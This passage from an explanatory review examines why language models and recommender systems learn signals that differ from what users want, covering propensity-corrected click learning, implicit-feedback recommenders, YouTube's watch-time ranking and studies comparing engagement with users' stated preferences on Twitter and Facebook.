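Andreas's argument and the GPT-3 failures are compatible, because a model can infer a person's goal without serving it. Suppose someone writes in a post that their tap is dripping, it is past midnight and they have an exam in the morning. A well-trained model may infer that they want silence and use that to predict the next line of their post, perhaps "I've tried putting a towel in the sink". The inference improves the prediction but doesn't help the writer. To help, the model would have to predict a different author, someone who reads the post and wants the writer to get some sleep.

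It is therefore worth separating three things that people tend to run together when they say that a model "understands what users want":

- **Knowledge of human goals in general.** People with dripping taps often want quiet or a lower water bill, and many would rather not pay a plumber. Web text is full of this, and a model needs it for prediction.
- **The ability to infer a particular writer's goal from context.** Pretraining encourages this as far as it improves predictions, and only from what the person wrote. If the person didn't mention the exam, the model has to fall back on what most people with dripping taps want.
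- **The disposition to serve the present user.** Web text shows people helping each other, but it also shows them ignoring, mocking and selling things to each other. Training on all of it gives a model no standing reason to choose the helper's part.

A con artist has plenty of the first two and uses them against the victim. GPT-3 had a fair amount of both but didn't use them for anyone in particular. InstructGPT's training mainly added the disposition to use them for the user, which fits OpenAI's view that the training unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had.

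A model disposed to serve its user can still misjudge what the user wants. When Ouyang and colleagues gave InstructGPT the question about eating socks, it politely offered several theories about why people might need to. It responded as an assistant would, but treated the question as serious when it was a joke or a mistake. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) cites another failure of this kind, in which models select the correct option in a multiple-choice question even when instructed to do otherwise. They have learned what people usually want from such questions, and this overrides the present user's instruction.

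### Instruction data before post-training

Models newer than GPT-3, which dates from 2020, often answer questions before any post-training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 maths questions to several pretrained models and had another model judge whether each reply tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Given only the question, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, but it did so more often when the researchers put the question in a template that introduces a user and an assistant.

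Qwen's developers had pretrained its maths versions partly on question-answer pairs from chat models, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this explains the result. If so, Qwen isn't a counterexample to the mismatch, because its training text was no longer ordinary web text. The behaviour also depended heavily on the question's format. One Qwen maths model averaged 38.2% on five tests when it received bare questions and 0.0% when the questions came in DeepSeek's template. A person would want the answer whichever format the question came in, so the model had probably learned to recognise a familiar layout more than to respond to the asker's purpose. The asker's goal is also easy to guess in maths, since nearly everyone who asks a maths question wants the solution.

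Some recent pretrained models do not behave like Qwen. The developers of Lucie, a multilingual model, released versions with instruction training partly because, as *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) explains, models straight from pretraining "have not learned basic skills like answering questions". But *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on instructions during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

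Small amounts of instruction data seem to make a difference. *UltraBERT* (2026) trained a model to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one, using a mixture with 2.5% instruction data, and the model followed instructions "to some extent" without further tuning. In *OctoThinker* (2025), a 1% share in mid-training led to better results after reinforcement learning. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) has the cleanest comparison, between two training runs from the same starting point, one with 7% instruction data and one without. The instruction data raised scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by about 7 points. That is a large gain, but an exam score mostly measures whether a model knows the material and the format, and is weak evidence of whether it does what a user asks.

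All this makes it hard to say how much post-training now contributes. The InstructGPT comparison began with a model trained mostly on web text, whereas a current model may have trained on millions of instructions before post-training starts. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) suggests that instruction-tuned models still rely on patterns from pretraining, citing their trouble with unusual variants of familiar tasks, such as addition in base 9.

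*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) goes furthest, replacing ordinary pretraining text altogether. The researchers collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction datasets, and turned them into about 18 million templates by replacing specific details with blanks. For example, "How do I fix a dripping tap?" might become "How do I fix a [household fault]?" Their system matches each template to web documents that could answer it, fills in the blanks, and builds an answer with at least 80% of its text taken from the document. Another model then scores the question-answer pairs and discards the weak ones.

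Models trained from scratch on these pairs did better on three tests of how well a model responds to requests than models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents. The new models still learned by predicting tokens, so this supports the view that the mismatch comes from the text. But if the system matches the tap template to a page about squeaky hinges, nobody typed the resulting question, and the page's author wasn't replying to it. A model can learn from the pair how to answer such a question, but not whether the answer gave anyone what they needed.

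## How do systems learn from clicks, viewing time and purchases?

When a language model learns from a page of text, the next word on the page is the right answer. Search logs don't include the label developers usually want, which is relevance, or how well a result suits the query. If someone searches for "dripping tap" and opens the third result, the developer has to decide what that click implies about the relevance of that result and the two above it. Recommender systems, which choose videos, programmes or products for people who may not have searched for anything, pose the same problem. Both kinds of system score the available items and show people the highest-scoring ones, so labelling mistakes affect what people see next.

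### Where people look before they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked people's eye movements to find out how much a click reveals. They asked 34 Cornell University students to use Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and got usable eye recordings from 29 of them. In a second round with 22 students (16 usable recordings), they used a server between the students and Google to show one group the normal results, another the top two results swapped, and a third the whole list reversed. None of the students suspected that results had been altered. Separate judges, who saw the results in random order, ranked them by how promising their summaries looked.

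The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. Google might simply have put the better result first, so the researchers compared the clicks with the judges' rankings. When students in the normal group clicked on just one of the top two, the first result got 19 of 20 clicks if the judges preferred it, and still got 5 of 7 if they preferred the second. With the top two swapped, the result shown first got 10 of 17 clicks even when the judges thought the second was better. The researchers call this "trust bias", because people seem to assume that Google has put the best result on top.

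These are small numbers from a few students who knew Google well, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size. The bias may also have changed since. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, found what its title states.

Students who got the reversed list didn't follow the ranking blindly. They looked at more results and clicked further down the list, at an average position of 4.03, compared with 2.66 in the normal group. But they also settled for worse results. Among clicks on the top five positions, the judges' average rank for the clicked results was 3.27 (1 being the best), compared with 2.67 in the other two groups. A click therefore depends on the alternatives as well as the result itself, and a mediocre page about taps will get more clicks if the pages around it are worse.

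For this reason, Joachims and colleagues advised against treating a click as proof that a page is relevant, and found that comparisons between results worked better. If someone clicks on results 1, 3 and 5, they probably saw results 2 and 4 and skipped them, so result 3 is probably better than result 2, and result 5 is probably better than both 2 and 4. In the first round, 80.8% of these comparisons matched a judge's preference, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement among the judges themselves. In the second round, the comparisons matched the judges' view of the summaries 83.1% of the time and of the actual pages 78.2% of the time. Some drop is to be expected, since people choose a result before reading the page.

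### Dividing clicks by the chance that someone looked

Skipped results are difficult to train on because every comparison favours a lower result over a higher one. A system can satisfy all of these comparisons by reversing the list, and Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) note in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that systems trained this way tend to do so. Another option is to average clicks over many people who typed the same query, but people phrase their queries too differently for that to work everywhere. In the eye-tracking study, 34 students had the same ten questions, yet 70% of their queries occurred only once, according to the longer version of the study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007).

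The 2016 paper corrects each click individually. It starts from a simple model of how clicks happen:

chance of a click = chance of looking × chance of clicking after looking

The chance of looking depends only on the result's position. *To Model or to Intervene* (2019), which compares this approach with live experiments on users, calls it the "propensity". Dividing the observed click rate by the propensity gives the rate among people who looked. Suppose a search engine shows two results 1,000 times each, with A near the top and B further down:

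| Result | Chance of looking | Clicks | Raw rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 240 | 0.24 | 0.24 ÷ 0.8 = 0.30 |
| B | 0.2 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 ÷ 0.2 = 0.50 |

A got more than twice as many clicks as B, but only because more people saw it. A larger share of the people who saw B clicked on it, so the correction ranks B above A.

To train a ranking system, the researchers use the same division to give every possible ranking a penalty:

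penalty = Σ (position in the new ranking ÷ chance of looking when the person clicked)

Training adds up the penalties for all the clicks and favours the order with the lower total. Putting A first and B second gives a total of 240 × 1/0.8 + 100 × 2/0.2 = 1,300. Putting B first gives 240 × 2/0.8 + 100 × 1/0.2 = 1,100, so training favours B. Without the division, the totals would be 440 with A first and 580 with B first, and A would stay on top. The method works because the division offsets the effect of position on clicks. If people look at a result only a fifth as often, it gets a fifth as many clicks, but each one counts five times as much. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (2020) states that a model trained on clicks weighted this way will converge to one trained on true relevance labels.

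A search engine can't see where its users look, so it has to estimate the propensities indirectly. The 2016 paper uses a swap test. For a small share of searches, the engine swaps the top result with a lower one and records how often people click the moved result in its new position. If a page gets clicks from 20% of people at the top and 5% at position eight, people presumably look at position eight a quarter as often as the top. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every propensity by the same number doesn't change which ranking has the lowest penalty.

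Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel first tested the method on simulated clicks, using a Yahoo dataset in which people had already judged the relevance of the results. About a third of the simulated clicks were mistakes. With enough clicks, the corrected system came close to one trained directly on all the human judgements. The uncorrected system hardly improved with more data, because the extra clicks repeated the same bias. The uncorrected system did better when clicks were scarce, because the correction gives very large weights to a few clicks from low positions. Setting a minimum propensity reduces that problem.

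They then ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles, using a week of swaps and three weeks of clicks. In a trial that mixed results from two systems on one page, the corrected system beat the uncorrected one on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102. Against the engine's hand-tuned ranking, it won on 87 queries, lost on 48 and tied on 83. These results are good evidence that the correction improves rankings in practice, though users' clicks determined which system won.

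### What the corrected rate measures

B's corrected rate of 0.50 estimates how often people would click on B if they looked at it, not how often B would help them. *To Model or to Intervene* assumes that any document a user clicks on is relevant. The 2016 paper allows for mistaken clicks and proves that they don't change which ranking is best, as long as people who look are more likely to click on a relevant result than on an irrelevant one. But its proof assumes that every irrelevant result has the same chance of a mistaken click. A page called "Stop any drip in 10 seconds" will attract more mistaken clicks than a page with an honest title, and correcting for position doesn't remove that advantage.

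Google's researchers have studied a milder version of this. The blog post *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010) describes their experiments on how bold type in titles and summaries changes click rates, which they ran to find out how far people choose eye-catching results over relevant ones.

Trust bias is also only partly solved. The swap test measures the full effect of a higher position on clicks, including any extra trust. Dividing by the result would therefore remove the trust effect if trust raised clicks by the same proportion for all pages, but it probably helps bad pages more, since a good page would have got the click anyway. The 2016 paper suggests letting the chance of clicking depend on position too. Even then, B's rate would depend partly on how bad its neighbours were.

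### Repeated viewing as confidence

A search results page records what the engine offered, but a television log records only what someone watched. The viewer may dislike the other programmes, may never have heard of them or may have been out that evening. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) faced this problem in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, when they built a recommender for a digital TV service with no ratings to learn from.

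Leaving out the blanks doesn't work, because then the data contains only things that people watched and the system never learns what they don't want. Treating viewing time as a rating is also a mistake. Someone might see their favourite film once and watch a series they quite like every week. Hu and colleagues therefore split each record into two numbers. The preference is 1 if the person watched the programme at all and 0 if they didn't. The confidence is how far the system should rely on that preference:

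confidence = 1 + 40 × number of times watched

If someone never watched a programme, the system treats that as weak evidence of dislike and assigns preference 0 with confidence 1. One viewing gives preference 1 with confidence 41, and three viewings give preference 1 with confidence 121. The extra viewings raise the system's confidence that the person likes the programme, but not its estimate of how much they like it. The same applies to shopping. A single purchase might be a gift, but someone who keeps buying the same coffee probably drinks it.

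The model represents each viewer and each programme as a list of numbers. It predicts a preference by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. Training adjusts the lists to minimise

Σ confidence × (preference − prediction)²

over every combination of viewer and programme, plus a term that keeps the numbers small. A given error on a programme that someone watched three times costs 121 times as much as the same error on one they never watched.

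The researchers used four weeks of records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes. Some boxes had counted hundreds of viewings of one programme, often because a video recorder was taping it for hours a day, so the team replaced the simple formula for weighting programmes with one that grows much more slowly as viewings increase. People also leave the television on when they go to bed, so the team halved the weight of the third programme after a channel change and reduced the weight of the fifth to almost nothing.

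To test the model, they ranked all the programmes for each viewer and checked where the ones that the viewer watched in the following week appeared. They excluded programmes that the viewer had already watched during the four weeks, since those are easy to predict. Lower percentages are better, and a random ranking would average 50%:

| Method | Average position in the list |
|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first | 16.46% |
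| Viewing amounts treated as ratings | 13.40% |
| Similar programmes to those already watched | 10.74% |
| Preference only, without confidence | 10.49% |
| Preference with confidence | 8.56% |

The second, fourth and fifth rows use the same type of model with lists of 100 numbers, so comparing them gives fairly clean evidence that separating preference from confidence helps. With lists of 200 numbers, the full method reached 8.35%.

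Hu and colleagues acknowledged that this test measures only how well a model predicts what people will watch, whereas a recommender is supposed to point people to things they might not have found themselves. They thought that would be difficult to measure without in-depth user studies and surveys. They also found that more data on a household barely improved the predictions, except for households with almost no history. They suspected that the heaviest viewing came from several people sharing one television.

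### Why YouTube replaced clicks with watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes YouTube's recommender as having one model that picks candidate videos and another that ranks them. The ranking model predicts watch time per impression rather than clicks. An impression is counted each time YouTube shows someone a video's title and picture. According to a passage from the paper quoted in Shopify's guide for video makers, ranking by clicks "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete", known as clickbait.

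The training examples are impressions with and without a click. *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), a summary of the paper, explains that each clicked example carries the time that the person spent watching. That time then becomes the example's weight, while an impression without a click has a weight of 1, as *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* sets out. Training on these weights gives the model the following estimate for a group of similar impressions:

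estimate = total watch time ÷ number of impressions without a click

The estimate is total watch time divided by the number of impressions without a click. Because most people scroll past most videos, this is close to the average watch time per impression. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. "Plumbers HATE this trick" gets 200 clicks, but people leave after half a minute, for a total of 100 minutes. "Replacing a tap washer" gets 50 clicks and people watch for six minutes, for a total of 300 minutes. The estimates are 100 ÷ 800 = 0.125 minutes for the first video and 300 ÷ 950 = about 0.32 minutes for the second. The washer video therefore ranks first by watch time, although it would rank second by clicks.

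Watch time has its own bias, towards longer videos. If another video explained the washer just as well in 90 seconds, it would need four times as many clicks to get the same total watch time. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Youtube Recommendations (Paper Summary)* (2017), YouTube's live experiments also measured success by watch time, so they wouldn't necessarily reveal this bias.

Studies have found that time spent means different things in different activities. In *Using Interaction Data to Predict Engagement with Interactive Media*, Carlton, Brown and colleagues (2021) studied an interactive episode of a BBC technology programme and found that time spent on it helped predict how engaged people said they were in a survey. The survey came after the credits, so it missed everyone who had given up earlier. They also cite findings about search that a long stay on a page after a click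 goes with satisfaction, but a long session without any click often means the person didn't find what they wanted. The 2005 eye-tracking paper cites a study in which reading time didn't indicate relevance at all, because it varied so much between people and tasks. A developer therefore needs to know roughly what someone is doing before deciding whether more time is a good sign.

YouTube has since added other signals. Fortune (2019) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that the company changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Google's help page for video makers lists average time viewed, average percentage viewed, likes and surveys after watching. Counting the percentage viewed helps short videos, but a viewer who gets the answer halfway through and leaves lowers that percentage.

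### Items that nobody saw

All these methods learn from what people did with the items they were shown. If the engine never shows a page, nobody clicks on it, and no correction can produce an estimate from zero clicks. This gap in the data is called exposure bias. The proof in the 2016 paper requires that people have some chance of seeing every relevant result. In the live test, the researchers measured propensities down to position 21 and, as a practical guess, used the value for position 21 for everything below it.

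A company's log also omits whatever its customers do elsewhere. If someone looks at taps in an online shop and then buys one from a competitor, the first shop's log is the same as if they had bought nothing. In *Learning to Infer Unobserved Behaviors*, Sinha, Anand and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate each customer's visits to competing sites from the gaps between their visits to one electronics shop. They had no records from the competitors, so they tested the method on simulated data built from the shop's own log.

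Exposure bias gets worse when the system trains on behaviour that its own choices produced. Suppose instead that A and B are equally good, and that 30% of the people who look at either one click on it. A happens to start in the higher position, so it gets 240 clicks to B's 60. A system without the correction estimates that A is four times as good and keeps it there. After ten rounds, A has 2,400 clicks to B's 600, and the system has ten times as much evidence for a difference that its own ranking created. Dividing by the propensities would break this feedback loop for B, but it would not help a new page C that the engine had never shown, even if everyone who saw C would prefer it.

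The direct solution is to show some people results in a random order. This gives every item a chance to be seen, but Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel point out that it also makes the results worse for the people in the experiment. Their swap test is a compromise that worsens the results less because it moves only two at a time.

Recommenders are especially prone to feedback loops because they choose much of what people see. The television researchers couldn't yet track how viewers reacted to their recommendations. Once a system like theirs is in use, the next month's log will include programmes that people watched because the system suggested them. Their model predicted popular programmes much better than obscure ones and tended to recommend familiar shows it had plenty of data on. Recommending those shows produces still more data on them. The researchers suggested giving unwatched programmes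 different levels of confidence depending on whether they were available to the viewer, which would at least stop the system from counting them all as equally disliked.

A video's click rate also depends on its audience. A YouTube director named Beaupré told PPC Land, a marketing news site, that the rate predictably falls as YouTube shows a video to people beyond the channel's core fans. The video is no worse, so a developer who compares its click rate with that of a video shown only to fans will underrate it.

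### Recommenders that predict the next action

Some recent recommenders, called generative recommenders, are trained much like language models. They treat a person's log as a sequence of items and actions. The tap owner's sequence might be a search for "dripping tap", a click on a washer video, half the video watched and a return to the results. The model learns to predict the next step, as a language model learns to predict the next word. To make a recommendation, it generates a likely next item, so it doesn't need to score every candidate separately.

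The order of events can matter. A model like that of Hu and colleagues adds up a person's viewing over a month, so it would treat someone who watched three videos about taps last night much like someone who watched one a week. A sequence model can learn that people who watch three in a row tend to look for a plumber next.

But as with web text, the likely continuation isn't always the useful one. If most people who have watched three tap videos at midnight go on to watch a fourth, a well-trained model will suggest a fourth. Exposure bias also remains, because the sequence contains only actions that an earlier recommender made possible. A developer can add what was on the screen to the sequence so that the model can distinguish a video someone skipped from one they never saw. The data still doesn't include people's reactions to videos that never appeared.

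Developers can also change the score that the system is meant to maximise. Beaupré told PPC Land that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that YouTube doesn't want to assume "that all time is valuable". He said the aim is long-term value to the user, which YouTube measures by whether people come back and feel that the site was worth their time. Clickbait is less effective at bringing people back than at getting a single click, because a viewer who feels cheated may stay away. Return visits are also a slower and less specific signal. Someone may return the next day because the washer video worked and they now trust the site, or because the tap is still dripping and they need another video.

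## How far does engagement differ from what users say they value?

Clicks, watch time and return visits all come from the log, so researchers need a second measurement, such as the user's own answer about each item, to find out how far these signals mislead about what users value. Comparing the two shows how serious the inversion problem is for a recommender, which "predicts clicks but hopes to identify preferences" (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023, *The Inversion Problem*).

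### Which tweets users wanted to see

In 2023, Twitter (now X) chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users wanted the tweets Twitter chose. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in a random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter, and answered questions about emotions and politics.

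The chronological set is a useful comparison because it already reflects people's choice of accounts. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either timeline, so any extra anger in the algorithm's timeline comes from the ranking. The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones:

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| User wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
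| User wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all topics | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing side | −0.17 |

The unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much the answers vary. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, one SD can't be larger than 1. So 0.06 is equivalent to at most 6 in every 100 answers moving from "indifferent" to "yes", and −0.18 to at most 18 in every 100 moving from "indifferent" to "no".

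For tweets in general, the algorithm's choices roughly matched what users wanted. Users slightly preferred them to the latest tweets, and reading them made people a little happier as well as angrier. But the political tweets it picked were much angrier, and users wanted them less. Since users still preferred the algorithm's choices overall, it probably did reasonably well on non-political tweets.

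But a lead of 0.06 SD over chronological order is small for a system with so much data, especially since the ranking had a large effect on behaviour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. A developer with only the logs would conclude that users greatly preferred the ranked version.

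The audit has several weaknesses. It compared participants' wishes with the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected, not with the tweets they clicked on. The participants had agreed to install an extension and were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 election survey (53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33%). They also had to answer questions about about twenty tweets in a row, which is tiring and unlike how people normally read Twitter.

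A more basic objection is that people's answers may reflect what they wish they valued. Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than statements, partly because people may tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear. A participant might say no to a furious political tweet because that seems the mature answer, then read ten of them on Twitter that evening. The survey can't rule this out. However, participants also said they wanted fewer tweets from people who disagreed with them, which isn't very flattering to admit, so they weren't simply giving answers that made them look good.

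### What a timeline of wanted tweets would leave out

Milli and colleagues found those answers about opponents when they simulated a third timeline. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, they kept the ten with the best answers, breaking ties at random. People were bound to want these tweets more, because the tweets were chosen using their own answers, so the informative results are the other changes. The new timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety than the algorithm's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and contained less hostility between political sides.

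Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents. Hostility fell because the timeline contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers found no significant difference between how this timeline and the algorithm's affected readers' opinions of either side. Ranking by stated preference might therefore make people's feeds more pleasant but show them less from people who disagree with them.

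People may also value things they wouldn't endorse in a questionnaire. A voter could dislike every tweet from the other party, answer "no" to each, and still be glad to know what the other party thinks. The survey asked about tweets one at a time, so it couldn't record a preference about the overall mix of tweets.

Milli and colleagues tried another version that broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet. This greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without showing people more from their own side. Twenty tweets shared three possible scores, so ties must be common and the rule had a lot of influence. But the researchers decided for themselves that hostility was bad, rather than inferring it from users' answers. The simulation was also exploratory and had few tweets to choose from, about half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. People might well accept polite tweets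 from opponents if the pool had more of them.

### Rushed choices and Facebook's two rankings

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) suspected that the gap between engagement and what users say they value depends on how much people think before they act. They studied favouritism towards one's own group because psychologists have found that snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones. If so, an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should pick up prejudice that its users wouldn't endorse.

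In their first lab experiment, 981 people chose four films from recommendations by strangers. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a countdown in milliseconds. Unrushed participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group. For rushed participants, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places above the rest, while the one trained on unrushed choices ranked them about one place above.

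A second experiment, on 753 white men, is less convincing. The own-group preference was 0.8 points when participants weren't rushed and 0.5 points when they were, and neither figure was statistically significant. Yet the algorithm trained on rushed choices again showed more bias, 3.3 places compared with 1.9 for the one trained on unrushed choices. Agan and colleagues point out that algorithms average over many choices, which can reveal a bias too small to detect in the raw data. That doesn't explain why the rushed data produced the more biased algorithm when the rushed choices showed slightly less own-group preference.

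Agan (2025), in a trial registration also called *Automating Automaticity*, planned a larger repeat with 3,200 white men, some of whom would have only one minute. Data collection had not finished when the registration was last updated, in July 2025. According to the plan, the smallest effect of rushing that the repeat could reliably detect is 2.1 percentage points. The difference in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so a null result would be weak evidence that rushing has no effect.

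Agan and colleagues interviewed 662 American Facebook users over Zoom while the users shared their screens. Each user looked at the first 60 posts in their News Feed and rated the ones posted by people from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). The interviewers recorded the apparent race of each person who had posted, but didn't tell participants that the study was about race.

Facebook tended to rank posts higher when users rated them as more wanted. But among posts that users wanted equally, those from their own racial group ranked 1.19 places higher on average. The users' ratings did not favour their own group. A post from someone's own group in the bottom quarter of their ratings ranked about as high as another group's post in the next quarter up. At that end of the scale, moving up a quarter in the ratings corresponded to a rise of only about one place in 60, so the ranking followed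 stated preferences quite loosely.

The researchers repeated the exercise with Facebook's friend suggestions for 436 of these users. In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents said they thought harder about whom to add as a friend than about which posts to interact with, so the theory predicts less bias in the suggestions. The researchers detected none, and their margin of error excludes an effect larger than about 0.19 places. A study of 200 Facebook users in India, which compared Hindus with Muslims, found a similar pattern. Own-group posts ranked 1.11 places higher in the News Feed, while the effect for friend suggestions was about a fifth of a place. However, the sample was too small to exclude an effect of up to 0.84 places for friend suggestions.

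All this fits the theory, but the two rankings differ in many ways besides how carefully people think. For suggested friends, the interviewers also asked how familiar each person was, rather than how much the user wanted to add them. This weakens one of the researchers' replies to the worry that participants hid their prejudices. They argue that such dishonesty should have distorted the friend-suggestion results too, but people have less reason to lie about whether they recognise someone. Their stronger reply is that none of the 50 participants they asked had guessed the study was about race, and that faking even-handedness would have meant keeping a running tally over 60 posts.

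The study also recorded the behaviour of 104 users. Posts by members of their own group made up 44.7% of the ten posts they rated highest, 50.5% of the first ten in their News Feed and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on. Exposure bias accounts for part of the last figure, but a system that learned from those reactions would still overestimate how much these users wanted posts from their own group.

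Following people's stated wishes would have shown Facebook users more posts from other racial or religious groups, but Twitter users fewer tweets from political opponents. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side is partly deliberate, so people still do it when they stop and think.

### People who pay to use their phones less

Seeing whether people will restrict their own future behaviour is a more demanding test of what they value than asking them in a survey. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) describes such a test, run in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults who had Android phones. An app installed for the study measured the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

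A randomly selected group could set a daily limit for each app. New limits took effect the next day, and participants usually couldn't override them on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits low enough to constrain their use and kept using them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits, which suggests they valued being able to restrain their own impulsive use.

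The other treatment offered people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Social media use is therefore partly a habit, in that using the apps now makes people use them more later.

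Allcott and colleagues put both results into an economic model and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. They measured only 22 of those minutes directly. The rest comes from modeling how habits build up, which depends on simplifying assumptions, though most of the alternatives they tried gave larger effects.

These participants accepted a restriction and kept it, which largely answers the objection that people who say they want less screen time are only trying to sound virtuous. But the study's surveys had guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and a limit button alone would probably have had a smaller effect. The participants had also volunteered for a study of phone use. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate, so an unusual age or education profile doesn't appear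 to have inflated it, but reweighting can't correct for the participants' interest in the subject.

The average also hides large differences between people. A later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates that self-control problems add under 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. Time spent is therefore a decent record of how long the first group would have chosen to spend, but a bad one for the second, and a viewing log doesn't show which minutes a person would have ruled out that morning. The brief also notes that the data predate the boom in short videos, which may have changed how much people overuse these apps.

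Overuse doesn't mean that people would be better off without the product. Someone can wish they had spent less time on YouTube last night and still be very glad that it exists. The brief estimates the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American users, while estimates of the value that users get from individual platforms run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

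### What platforms learned from asking users

The companies have tested many ways to supplement engagement, mostly in private. Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a one-day workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms, and on public sources such as leaked Facebook documents. The companies' claims at the workshop are hard to check, and people who work on improving feeds may be more inclined than most to believe the work is worthwhile.

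Both groups of evidence partly support engagement as a measure of what users value. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Several platforms reported that such losses last for months or years, which is hard to explain if people get nothing they value from a ranked feed. The chronological feeds also contained more posts from untrustworthy sources (70% more on Facebook), because the normal ranking used quality scores as well as predicted engagement.

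A quality score rates the item itself, regardless of who is looking at it. For example, paid raters or a classifier might mark a post as clickbait. Such scores often conflict with engagement, but the conflict can fade with time. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed many of the quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it, so a test of the usual length would have favoured the wrong choice in both cases.

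Platforms also survey users about individual items, asking, for example, whether a post was worth their time. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop did this. Only a small sample of users sees each question, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explain only about 4% of the variation. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, a post with an above-average prediction has about a 56% chance of getting an above-average answer, compared with 50% by chance. Such predictions are still useful over billions of posts, but they are much less accurate than the actual answers used in the Twitter simulation.

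Survey wording also affects the results. Workshop participants had seen clear differences between asking "Do you like this post?" and asking whether it was good for the world. Most people give a four or five on any five-point scale, so YouTube tried one that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation, in which case the survey partly reflected what the company already believed.

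Adding predicted survey answers to the ranking changes what people see. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding a "worth your time" prediction to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with users staying in the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

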